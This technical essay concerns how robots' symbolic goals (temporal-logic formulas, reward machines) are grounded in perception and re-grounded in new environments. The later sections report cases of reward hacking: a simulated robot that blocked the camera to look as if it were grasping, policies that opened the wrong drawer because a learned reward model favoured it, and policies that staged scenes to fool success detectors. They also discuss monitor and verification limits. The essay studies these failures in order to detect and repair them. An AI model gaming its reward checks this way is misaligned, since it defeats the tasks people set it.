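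The method first turns sensor readings into probabilities. Take the office grid with two coffee machines among its 108 cells, and a sensor that is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is there. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that coffee is really there is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) = 0.65

because false alarms from the other 106 cells are more than half as common as correct reports. Prob-IRM then works as follows.

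1. It draws several possible label sequences from each recorded episode. In this case, about two thirds of them include coffee at that step.
2. It marks each sequence as a success, a failure or unfinished, which it knows for certain.
3. A program called ILASP searches for a small machine that explains the sequences. It pays a penalty for each one it leaves unexplained, with higher penalties for sequences that came up often. A rare sequence, which may be a sensor error, is cheap to ignore.
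4. The agent trains with this machine and a belief over its states.
5. After each episode, the program compares the belief with the true outcome. If the agent succeeded and the belief in success was 0.9, the error is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. If the belief was 0.1, the error is 2.3. When the average error passes a threshold, the program looks for a better machine.

A good policy repeats the same successful route and stops supplying examples of failure. Prob-IRM therefore also generates examples from its current machine, to retain valid sequences that have become rare.

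Parac and colleagues report that agents trained this way performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines and better than a recurrent network without a machine. However, the belief update again treats repeated readings as independent. If the robot waits on the coffee cell and the sensor reports coffee a second time, the belief rises from 0.65 to 0.88, even if a reflection caused both reports. The method also needs a reliable judge of success. A supervisor can often judge this during training, but the robot may not have a supervisor after it moves to another building.

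### Beliefs for a planner

A planner needs probabilities for whole symbolic states. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, the designer's rules about which symbols exclude or imply each other can greatly reduce the number of states to consider. Three objects and four places give 12 propositions of the form "the cup is on the shelf", which have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of truth values. If no object can be in two places at once, 5³ = 125 combinations remain. If every object must also be in one of the four places, 4³ = 64 remain.

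These rules only exclude impossible states. They don't represent errors that occur together, such as when glare makes the model misread both the cup and the plate, or errors that repeat in the next image from the same camera. A designer who knows about such a cause can add it to the model as a hidden fact, such as "the camera is dazzled", and make both readings depend on it.

### Looking again, holding back or going ahead

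Once the robot has a belief, it can compare the value of each option. Suppose its belief that a cup holds coffee is 0.32. A correct delivery has a value of 1, a wrong one has a value of -1, and leaving the cup where it is has a value of 0. Taking another look subtracts 0.15 for time and effort.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deliver now | 0.32 − 0.68 = −0.36 |
| Leave the cup | 0 |
| Look from a new angle, with separate errors | 0.07 |
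| Look from the same angle, where any error would repeat | −0.15 |

Looking from a new angle is worth trying because a positive reading would raise the belief to 0.81, which would give delivery an expected value of 0.62. A positive reading occurs 36% of the time, so the expected value of looking is 0.22 before subtracting the penalty for looking. Repeating the earlier look is useless because it can't change the decision.

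More generally, if a wrong delivery has a penalty of c, the robot should deliver only when its belief is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 0.5 when c = 1. If the drink is for someone who must avoid caffeine and c is 10, the threshold is 0.91, and the robot would need a third independent positive reading.

An agent can gather evidence while carrying out its task. In the fourth world that Li and colleagues tested, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. The labelling models were least certain when the car was near the distance at which a pillar counted as touched, and the agents learned to drive closer. The best agent in the gold mine instead handled its uncertainty by digging at several cells. If two cells each have an independent 0.6 chance of holding gold, digging at both gives a 0.84 chance of getting at least one piece, even though the robot never finds out which cell held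 it.

The robot should hold back when no available observation could raise its belief above the threshold, for example when someone may have swapped two identical cups. It can then ask a person or choose an action it can undo. It can act on a weak belief if a mistake would do little harm, such as walking to the wrong room.

All these rules work only if the belief is not inflated. In the coffee example, five copies of one false alarm produce a belief of 0.86, well above the 0.5 threshold for an ordinary delivery. Unless the designer has measured how often errors repeat, it is safer to count all readings from the same viewpoint as one, much as Li and colleagues counted only the first dig at each cell.

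## Carrying a goal into a new environment

A designer who moves a robot to a new environment can keep the formula but has to check each of its symbols. The work has four steps:

1. List the symbols that the formula uses.
2. For each symbol, decide whether the new environment contains anything it refers to.
3. Build a new reader for each symbol that still has a referent. A reader is the part of the labelling function that determines whether one symbol is true.
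4. Relearn or replan the behaviour, because the routes and the sensor readings may have changed.

The office formula, ¬decoration U (coffee ∧ (¬decoration U office)), uses only three of the eight propositions, so the designer doesn't have to build readers for the mail or the four marked places. The designer should finish step 3 before starting step 4, because a policy trained on faulty labels learns the wrong task.

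The effect of a missing referent depends on the symbol's role in the formula. If the new building has no decorations, the formula reduces to F(coffee ∧ F office), which the robot can still satisfy. If the building has no coffee machine, the robot cannot satisfy the formula and should report this instead of substituting a water cooler. New readers are not enough when all of a goal's terms have lost their referents, as in de Blanc's ontological crisis.

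### From coordinates to a camera in the same building

Suppose the office robot will soon lose its position sensor and have to rely on the ceiling camera. While both sensors still work, the robot can visit each cell at different times of day, and L_grid can supply the labels for training a network on the camera's pictures.

Taking 20 pictures of each of the 108 cells produces 2,160 pictures and takes three hours at five seconds per picture. With two coffee machines, 40 of the pictures show the robot at one of them.

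The decorations are a problem, because the robot would break them by driving onto their cells to have its picture taken. The designer can avoid this by training the network to estimate the robot's position instead. If z(x) is the estimated position for picture x, the new labelling function is

L_cam(x) = L_grid(z(x))

The camera's view is fixed, so the network can probably learn from pictures of the neighbouring cells what positions on the decorated cells look like. The old policy takes coordinates as input, so it can use z(x) too and doesn't need retraining. If the network predicted labels directly, the designer would have to train a new policy on pictures, although the old policy could supply the right action for each picture while both sensors were running.

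L_grid can become outdated because it records where the decorations stood when somebody wrote it. If a cleaner moves a vase, the picture shows the change but the table doesn't.

### A building with no coordinate record

The robot moves to another building, which has a ceiling camera but no record of where things are. Neither L_grid nor z(x) fits the new floor plan, and the designer can't check a network that recognises coffee machines against its own output. The new labels therefore have to come from a person, a vision-language model, or someone who judges whether whole attempts succeeded.

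Before anyone labels a picture, the designer has to decide what the symbols cover:

| Symbol | What the new building contains | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | a machine of another make, and a vending machine that also sells coffee | does the vending machine count? |
| office | twelve offices | one particular office, or any of them? |
| decoration | vases and potted plants | do the plants count? |

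If the robot uses a planner, step 4 may then need little more than a new map. A robot that learns by trial and error has to explore again, preferably in a simulation so that it doesn't break real decorations while learning to avoid them.

### When one symbol becomes two

A symbol that covered one kind of thing in the old environment can also cover two in the new one. Suppose the robot's rules are to never stop in front of a door and to close every door after going through it. All the doors in the old building had handles, but some in the new building are automatic.

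Each rule can apply to doors with handles only or to both kinds, which gives four possible versions of the goal. All four are equivalent on every history from the old building, so the robot's past records can't show which one the designer meant. The best choice may differ between the rules. A robot that stops in front of an automatic door holds it open, so the first rule should probably cover both kinds. If the second rule covers both, the robot may wait beside an automatic door for it to close, but the door will stay open as long as the robot stands there.

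The designer therefore has three choices:

- Keep "door" broad and define it as "door with a handle or automatic door". The formula stays the same.
- Narrow "door" to doors with handles. The formula again stays the same, but now neither rule covers automatic doors.
- Replace "door" with two symbols and decide separately for each place where it occurs. This changes the formula.

The designer can choose between the definitions by finding a history that they classify differently, such as one in which the robot drives away while an automatic door is still open, and asking the user whether it counts as a failure. If the user treats automatic doors and doors with handles alike, the broad definition is enough for the goal. A planner may still need the narrower symbols, because opening a door with a handle requires a free gripper.

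### Restraining bolts

One way to limit the work is to keep the goal's sensors separate from the robot's. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, describe a device that does this and name it after one in Star Wars that restricts what a droid can do. The bolt holds formulas in finite-trace LTL or its extension LDLf, and has sensors of its own. After each step, it does the following:

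1. It reads its own features of the world, called fluents.
2. It updates the automaton for each formula.
3. It sends the learner the automaton's state and any reward.

The learner chooses its actions from its own features and the automaton's state, and never receives the fluents. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It has data on where the people and the items are. The bolt also has access to each person's identity, their age, and what they have been served, so it can reward the robot for serving everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors.

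The designer can replace the robot with one that has different sensors without changing the bolt, and the new robot learns its own policy. But if the bolt moves to another building, the designer has to ground its fluents again.

De Giacomo and colleagues present a proof that the learner can find an optimal policy without the fluents. One step of the proof requires that the fluents make no difference to what happens next once the automaton's state is known, which isn't always true. In their version of the video game Breakout, the learner's features describe the paddle and the ball, and only the bolt senses the bricks. A brick changes the ball's path, but the automaton records only which columns are gone. The learner still succeeded, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case. The bolt also can't guarantee obedience, even after training, because it only adds reward.

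In Breakout, the bolt required the learner to clear the columns from left to right. Two learners had the same rule, bolt sensors and learner features, but one could move and fire while the other could only move. The learner that could fire learned the task within five minutes with 4 × 6 bricks, and the one that could only move learned it within an hour with 4 × 5 bricks.

In Sapientino, a children's game about visiting coloured cells on a 5 × 7 grid, the two plotted results differ in both the robot and the rule. A robot that could move in all four directions had to visit two cells of each of seven colours, while one that had to turn before driving had to visit all three cells of each colour. At the simulated party, the robot learned to make all four deliveries to two guests in about a minute.

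### Imitation between agents with different states

A bolt can also pass a goal from one agent to another. In De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020), *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, an expert can perform a task but can't describe it. The bolt's sensors turn each of the expert's attempts into a sequence of fluents, such as "red, green, blue". The L* algorithm then builds an automaton that accepts the good sequences and rejects the bad ones. A second agent trains with that automaton in its bolt, and nobody has to specify how the two agents' states correspond.

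WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, a page that describes the experiments, gives the differences between the agents:

| Game | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | senses the paddle, can fire | senses the paddle and the ball's position and speed, can't fire |
| Sapientino | senses its x and y position, moves in four directions | also senses its orientation, has to turn before driving |
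| Minecraft-like grid | senses its x and y position, jumps to any resource or tool | also senses its orientation, has to turn and drive |

According to the conference poster by De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, the learner found the optimal policy in all three games. The researchers supplied the fluents, which had the same meaning for both agents, and used the original formula to mark the expert's sequences as good or bad. The experiments therefore show that a goal can still be used when the learner's state and actions change, if its labelling function is kept.

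### Reusing skills for new formulas

Even with the right labels, a robot could save effort by reusing old skills. *LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) cuts policies learned for earlier formulas into skills that a program can recombine. Each skill has one condition that holds while it runs and another that becomes true when it ends. The program estimates how often the skill ends with the second condition true from each starting cell. Given a new formula, it removes every transition of the reward machine that no skill can safely produce, then looks for a path through the rest, and the robot starts only if it finds one.

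For example, an agent may have learned to fetch an axe by a route that crosses a cell with wood. If the new task forbids touching wood before the axe, the program won't use that skill.

The tests used four maps of 19 × 19 cells with nine types of object. After training on 50 formulas, the agent satisfied more than 90% of 500 new ones and never irreversibly broke an ordering rule. LTL2Action, trained on the same 50 formulas, broke such rules about as often as an agent that acted at random. LTL2Action normally trains on far more formulas, so this was a hard test for it.

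The program estimates the skills' success by running them from the cells of one map. The skills can therefore be reused for new formulas on that map, but the success rates are not evidence that the skills would work on an unfamiliar map. Liu and colleagues also ran the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a room divided into 25 cells. The robot learned two delivery tasks in simulation and then completed eight new ones. Its skills were insufficient for two others, so it stopped, as intended.

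### A goal about all objects of one kind

With predicates, the same formula can apply when the number of objects changes. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac et al., 2025) uses first-order reward machines for tasks such as visiting all the yellow checkpoints on a grid and then going to the exit. An ordinary reward machine has to track which checkpoints the agent has visited, which takes up to 2ⁿ states for n checkpoints, or 64 for six. A first-order machine needs only one state with the condition ∀X Yellow(X), meaning "every yellow checkpoint". A separate memory stores the visits, and the policy receives one extra yes-or-no input per checkpoint.

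The first-order machines were also easier to learn from experience. For the task with two yellow checkpoints, the final search took 1.0 second for the first-order machine and 16.3 seconds for an ordinary one. On a longer task, the search for the first-order machine took 12.8 seconds, while the search for an ordinary machine timed out after an hour.

Ardon and colleagues then took the machine learned on a grid with two yellow checkpoints and reused it on grids with four and six. Each state of the machine had its own policy. They retrained the policy for visiting checkpoints, starting from the old one, and left the policy for reaching the exit unchanged. The agent learned both larger tasks much faster than from scratch. When they retrained both policies, the gain was moderate with four checkpoints and marginal with six. A single policy for the whole machine failed to transfer.

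The labelling function was given throughout and always identified the checkpoint and its colour correctly. In a real building, "all" is harder to ground than "yellow", because the robot needs a complete list of the objects. If the list omits one of six checkpoints, the robot will treat the other five as all of them.

### Symbols that travel with the agent

Symbols that describe the agent's immediate surroundings are easier to carry into a new environment. In *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2019), an agent learns symbols such as "dead end" or "standing above a ladder" from what it senses nearby.

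But the agent can't plan from its nearby surroundings alone. In James and colleagues' example building, the skill of moving inward from a dead end leads to a junction with a window half of the time and to one without a window otherwise. The result depends on which corridor the agent is in, so it looks random if the agent considers only its surroundings. The agent therefore adds a number for the place to the symbol, as in dead-end(X). In each new task, it works out the numbers by grouping the results of its own actions, and it counts how often each skill leads from one numbered place to another. They prove that the symbols and numbers together are enough to calculate whether a plan will work, if the agent can also recognise the goal on the map.

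The experiments used ten layouts in each of two simulated worlds. The agent collected data until its model assigned known two-step plans an average success probability above 0.75.

| World | Samples for a new model | Samples with portable symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Rod-and-Block, in which a rod moves past obstacles | about 600 | about 330 after two tasks |
| Treasure Game, a maze with ladders, keys and levers | about 1,600 | about 900 after four tasks, 700 after seven |

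Nobody labelled the places for the agent, but its sensors stayed the same in every task. A new camera would change the input from which it had learned "dead end".

### Object-centred agents in altered games

Other researchers give an agent objects instead of pixels and then alter the game. *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (2022) uses *Crafter*, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and makes tools. Agents that divided the image into objects did about as well as ordinary ones when the mix of objects was similar to that in training. In the three hardest settings, they scored 9.9, 9.3 and 8.0, while the better of two ordinary agents scored 9.2, 7.7 and 7.7. Dividing the image into objects helped but didn't solve the problem, since the advantage was small in the last setting.

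*HackAtari* (2024) provides 50 variations on 16 Atari games and uses them to show that existing agents often learn shortcuts that fail in altered versions. Two later papers test object-centred agents on such variations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) compares agents that receive object masks or lists of objects with one that receives pixels. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 13 games, with five runs each, and then alters the games.

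These tests can show whether a policy depends on irrelevant details, but they may not test whether the agent can find the objects. *OCAtari* (2023) keeps a list of the objects and their properties while the game runs. Some of the agents in the 2025 comparison get their input from this list, which a robot in a new building would not have.

### What changed in each study

| Study | Formula | Labelling function | Dynamics | Observations | Source of the labelling function |
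|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolts, Breakout | same | same | new actions | same features | researchers |
| Imitation with bolts | same goal, relearned from examples | same | new actions | new features | researchers |
| LTL-Transfer, grid | new | same | same | same | researchers |
| LTL-Transfer, Spot | new | same, over grid cells | simulation to physical robot | same grid cells | researchers |
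| FORM | same | extended to more checkpoints | same movements | same kind, more checkpoints | researchers |
| Portable symbols | new goals | symbols kept, place numbers relearned | new layouts | same sensors | the agent, from its own actions |
| Crafter | none, only a game score | none separate from the policy | new mix of objects | same kind of image | none, the trained network stayed the same |
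| Atari variations | none, only a game score | object list, for some agents | changed in some variations | changed in some variations | game software, for agents given the list |

None of these studies changed the agent's observations and then had it relearn the grounding without new labels. The imitation study with bolts changed the learner's features but kept the bolt's sensors. The agent with portable symbols relearned part of its grounding without labels, but it kept its sensors. With a new camera, it could group its experiences again by the same method, but somebody would still have to work out which new group corresponded to "coffee".

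## Testing whether the grounding still holds

After making new readers for a new building, the designer needs to know how often each one is wrong. The basic test is to have a person label pictures from that building that were not used in training, and compare the reader's output with the labels. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%. So after 300 correct readings, the designer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. With one error in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

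The pictures have to be independent. Three hundred consecutive video frames of one coffee machine provide little more evidence than a single picture. The designer should also test each symbol separately on pictures where it is true and on pictures where it is false. For example, if two of the office's 108 cells have coffee machines, 300 random pictures will include only about six with coffee. A reader that gets all six right could still miss coffee up to 39% of the time.

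The office formula has three symbols, so 300 pictures of each kind per symbol require 1,800 labels, which take two and a half hours at five seconds each. These labels also show whether a grounding learned from reward has swapped two symbols. With six separate bounds, the confidence that all of them hold could be as low as 70%. Raising it to 95% takes about 480 pictures of each kind per symbol.

### The same error rate in two patterns

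The bound applies only to pictures drawn the same way as the sample, and a trained policy doesn't choose its states at random. Suppose the robot starts 12 steps from the coffee machine and 4 steps from the water cooler. One reader falsely reports coffee in 1% of readings, at random. Another makes no random errors but always reads the water cooler as coffee. The table assumes that the readers' labels determine the reward and that both places are equally far from the office.

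| | Random false reports | Always wrong at the water cooler |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate over random cells | 1% | 0.9% |
| Where the trained robot goes | coffee machine | water cooler |
| Deliveries without coffee | about 10% | 100% |

The robot passes 11 cells on its way to the machine. If the errors are random, the chance of a false report in at least one of those cells is about 10%. Waiting for a false report would take 100 steps on average, so the robot does better by going to the machine. With the other reader, the robot can always get the same reward sooner by going to the water cooler.

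A test on 300 random cells has a 6% chance of missing the water cooler. If the misread state appeared in only 0.1% of pictures, the test would miss it 74% of the time. The robot also has to find this state during training, but one visit may be enough to start it learning the route.

### Policies that satisfied the detector and not the task

Researchers have used learned success detectors as rewards for years. In an early case from 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, with a reward learned from people's judgements of short videos. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers reported this as an example and gave no failure rate.

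Recent detectors based on vision-language models make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) shows Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 giving 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt to open a drawer and 2 out of 5 to a successful one. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the errors are. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes policies that learned to arrange the camera or the objects so that a model confidently reported success on an unfinished task.

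In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, with a vision-language model as the only source of reward. Over five runs, the reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

Such a failure is easy to notice if anyone checks the true success rate. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found one that is harder to notice because true success rises as well. A robot had to open the middle drawer of three, and a learned reward model called Robometer scored its attempts from camera images. Luo and colleagues measured the outcomes from the simulator's state, using 512 test attempts for each trained policy:

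| Reward used in training | Success | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned model | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| True completion, from the simulator | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Before training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Most of the failures were easy to recognise because the attempts made little progress. When compared only with wrong-drawer failures, successes scored higher 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

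Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Each possible attempt becomes more or less likely according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k × score)

where k is larger when training is stronger. The average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome, k = 2 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Training thus increases both at the expense of the low-scoring failures, even though successes score slightly higher. Under much stronger training, the outcome with the very highest scores takes over. In some of their runs this was the wrong drawer, and true success fell.

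The same rule correctly predicted the results when the robot had to stack a red cube. In one of three arrangements, training with Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. In the other two, it reduced that share to zero.

The policies trained in simulation also opened the wrong drawer on a physical robot. Over 120 trials, this happened 8.3% of the time with the starting policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. The size of the difference between the two trained groups is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 percentage points.

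### Reward machines with altered labels

Other studies have tested how well reward-machine agents withstand wrong labels. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained agents with perfect handwritten machines on correct labels, then removed or replaced observations at random and measured how much performance dropped.

*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents in one setting failed about 55% of the time when each label had a 50% chance of being wrong. In another setting, failures were rare, apparently because a false label did no harm once the agent had seen what its goal was. A false label before that point could lead the agent to pursue the wrong task.

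A designer can use the same procedure to find out which labels the task depends on most. However, randomly changing the labels given to a trained policy doesn't show what happens when a policy trains on faulty labels and can learn to seek out the errors.

### Labelling what the trained policy does

The most direct remedy is to test the readers on the states that the trained policy visits:

1. Train the policy while keeping the labelling function fixed.
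2. Stop training and record the policy's attempts in the new environment.
3. Have a person label every moment at which the reward machine changed state, and a random sample of other moments to find missed events.
4. Add these labels to the readers' training data, then retrain the readers and the policy.
5. Record new attempts and check them again.

If the designer checks 300 independent recorded successes and all of them are real, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of this policy's recorded successes are false. The designer has to start the count again after retraining, because the new policy may have found another state that the system misreads as success.

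In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) warn that an agent that learns its reward while pursuing it may steer the learning toward a reward that is easier to earn. Keeping the labels fixed during training reduces this risk, as does having the designer rather than the robot choose which pictures people label.

Some automatic corrections also depend on the environment staying the same. Parać and colleagues point out that an earlier method for improving a noisy labelling function assumes that each state always has the same label. The method therefore can't be used if the layout changes between episodes.

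Luo and colleagues offer a check that takes less work and is done before training. A person labels the starting policy's attempts as successes, wrong-object failures or other failures, and the reward model scores them. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace, training will probably make them more common. The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, seven of which they predicted in advance. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. But it can't cover a failure that the starting policy never produces, such as going to the water cooler when the robot has never gone there.

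### Repairs that need testing too

*VLAW* (2026) substantially reduced false positives by counting an attempt as successful only if the model assigns a probability above 0.8 to the answer "yes". A threshold helps less when the wrong outcome scores almost as high as the right one, as with Robometer and the drawers.

Gumbsch and colleagues instead have a second vision-language model rewrite the instruction until the detector makes fewer mistakes on a few demonstrations. For placing a can, the share of unfinished clips that the detector judged successful fell from 26.1% to 0%, but the share of successful clips it recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. These figures come from the same three demonstrations that guided the rewriting, so they don't test the detector on new data. But policies trained with the new instructions performed better, including on a physical robot.

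The new instructions can be odd, such as one that described a blue stick as red because that matched the model's interpretation of the images. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instructions may fit the demonstrations too closely to work if visual conditions later change. A designer who moves the robot should therefore test the detector again, and probably rewrite its instruction.

### Independent readers and single changes

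A second reader can reveal errors in the first if the two rarely make the same mistake. The designer can check this by collecting pictures that the first reader gets wrong and counting how many the second also gets wrong. Robometer and RoboReward-8B both rewarded opening the wrong drawer, so agreement between two similar models is weak evidence. A different kind of sensor is more likely to help, such as a switch on each drawer that shows which one moved.

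Another test is to change one object at a time and check that only the right labels change. In the office, the designer could cover the coffee machine, move a vase or replace the water cooler. The designer could also change the instruction. When Luo and colleagues named the upper drawer instead of the middle one, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer.

They used this idea to fix the reward. After each simulated attempt, their program moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its original place, rendered the images again, and scored them with Robometer. In the new images, a robot that had opened only the wrong drawer appeared to have done nothing. With this reward, success rose to 31.3%, and wrong-drawer failures ended at 16.0%, about the same as with the true reward. The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can move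 the objects back.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

Perfect labels don't guarantee that a policy uses the right information. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found an example in Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent always moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can learn to follow that paddle instead of the ball and still get high scores.

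Maps of the image regions that influenced the agent's actions looked sensible, but when Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent, the agent couldn't even catch the ball. Testing the score or the reader for "point won" would not have revealed this failure, because both were correct.

Their own agents make such mistakes easier to find. The agent receives a list of objects with their positions and other properties. A program computes relations such as distance and speed, and a small neural network learns to choose actions based on them. Another program converts the network into a decision tree that a person can read. The tree showed that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle. The researchers corrected this by removing the distance between the two paddles from the agent's inputs.

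This inspection depends on identifying the objects correctly. In the experiments, the game software supplied the list of objects. If a system misidentified objects, reading the tree would not reveal the error, just as reading a written goal would not.

### What monitors and proofs establish

A runtime monitor checks a formula while the system is operating, and can raise an alarm or stop the robot. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, describe monitors that work from images:

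1. A neural network estimates quantities such as the distance to a pedestrian, or how far they stayed above a safe limit over the last few moments.
2. On separate recordings with known true values, a program measures how much the network overestimates them.
3. The program chooses a margin that covers the error in about 90% of those recordings.
4. During operation, the monitor subtracts the margin and certifies a moment as safe only if the result is still on the safe side.

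For example, with a margin of 1.9 metres, the monitor certifies the moment as safe if the estimate is 2.5 metres above the safe limit. If the estimate is only 1.5 metres above the limit, the monitor reports the result as uncertain.

A monitor can meet the 90% guarantee and still miss many unsafe moments. In a test of one specification on recordings from Waymo cars, about 40 of every 1,000 moments were unsafe. One monitor certified 850 of every 1,000 moments as safe, including about 13 that were unsafe. Its certificates were thus right 98.5% of the time, but it had certified about a third of the unsafe moments. A stricter version, whose guarantee covers every moment of a recording at once, certified no unsafe moments but certified only 52% of all moments.

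The guarantee also assumes that new episodes are exchangeable with the recordings used to set the margin, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. A new building or a retrained policy can break this assumption. The designer then needs new recordings with known true values, and producing them takes much the same work as labelling the policy's own states.

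*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that learned modules for propositions are often brittle and don't match the intended meaning. Its monitor compares the current image with reference images. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a predicate such as "not holding the object" is true if the distance between the lists is below a threshold. The monitor doesn't need a separate classifier, but the meaning of the predicate now depends on the reference images, the network and the threshold, so a new environment may require new reference images.

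Labels can also get lost or reordered on their way to the monitor. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) presents a logic for working out which formulas a monitor can still check after such damage. The verdict on "coffee, then office" stays the same if a label arrives twice in a row, but changes if the two events arrive in reverse order. This analysis can show which kinds of damage matter, but not how often they occur.

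Formal verification calculates what a system can do before anyone runs it. When perception is a neural network, verification usually replaces the network with a simpler model. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses a table of error rates from 11,108 test samples, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate model for each environmental condition. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) computes bounds on the outputs of a model that replaces perception.

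The result is only as accurate as the model. If a table has a single row for all cells without a coffee machine, with a false-report rate of 1%, the calculation will assign a 1% risk to each visit to the water cooler, even if the real reader is always wrong there. A row for each cell would reveal the problem but require many more test pictures.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that accounts for the move to a new environment. The method builds a model with a range for each error rate and calculates the lowest probability that the system satisfies its formula. It then uses data from the new environment to estimate how likely the true rates there are to fall within those ranges. The result might be 90% confidence that at least 95% of runs are safe. The confidence drops if the new environment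 differs too much from the original one. The paper tests the method on a synthetic route-following task and a simulated car on a hill.

### Checklist

| Test | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Fresh labelled pictures for each symbol, both true and false | a reader that often errs on ordinary pictures |
| Random changes to the labels | a task that a few false labels can derail |
| Scores for the starting policy's failures | a wrong outcome that training would make more common |
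| Human labels for the trained policy's recorded successes | a misread state that the policy has learned to seek |
| A second reader with another kind of sensor | an error peculiar to the first sensor or model |
| One changed object at a time | a label or action that depends on the wrong object |
| Inspection of an object-level policy | reliance on something that merely accompanies the right object |
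| A runtime monitor with margins set in the new environment | a violation during operation, if it exceeds the monitor's own errors |
| Formal verification with measured error rates | a controller that is unsafe even if the readers err no more than measured |

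## Does the symbolic layer protect the goal?

Every test in the checklist assumes that the formula is still the right one and that each symbol has a correct reading to compare with. The case for stating goals in symbols depends on these assumptions. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. The formula stays the same when the sensors or the surroundings change.
2. Only the labelling function depends on perception.
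3. People can check and repair the reader for each symbol separately.
4. Every symbol still refers to something in the new environment, or in the system's new model of the world.

If all four hold, a change of perception costs at most a new set of labels.

### Who relies on the argument

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes AI systems that come with formal guarantees. A world model predicts the effects of a system's outputs, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it fails. The paper ranks specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, and neural networks serve as a learned labelling function that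 ties some of its concepts to physical states.

Others build on similar ideas. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction that can be used for verification. Daigle (2026) reports in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that CLARA, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, aims to integrate automated reasoning with machine learning.

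In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't solve the problem of safety and has only "moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to machines in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that its software would not fail because of internal bugs but proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

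Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

### A condition that the formula leaves out

Suppose that the marked place D in the old office is a server room, which the robot must never enter. The door was always locked, so nobody added this rule to the formula. In the new building the server room is open, and the shortest route from the coffee machine to the office leads through it. The robot drives through and satisfies φ. All its labels are correct, and the vocabulary is adequate, since it has a symbol for the room. Only a new formula helps:

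(¬decoration ∧ ¬D) U (coffee ∧ ((¬decoration ∧ ¬D) U office))

In general, let χ be a condition that the designer wants but didn't write. If every history in the old building that satisfies φ also satisfies χ, no data from that building can show that χ is missing.

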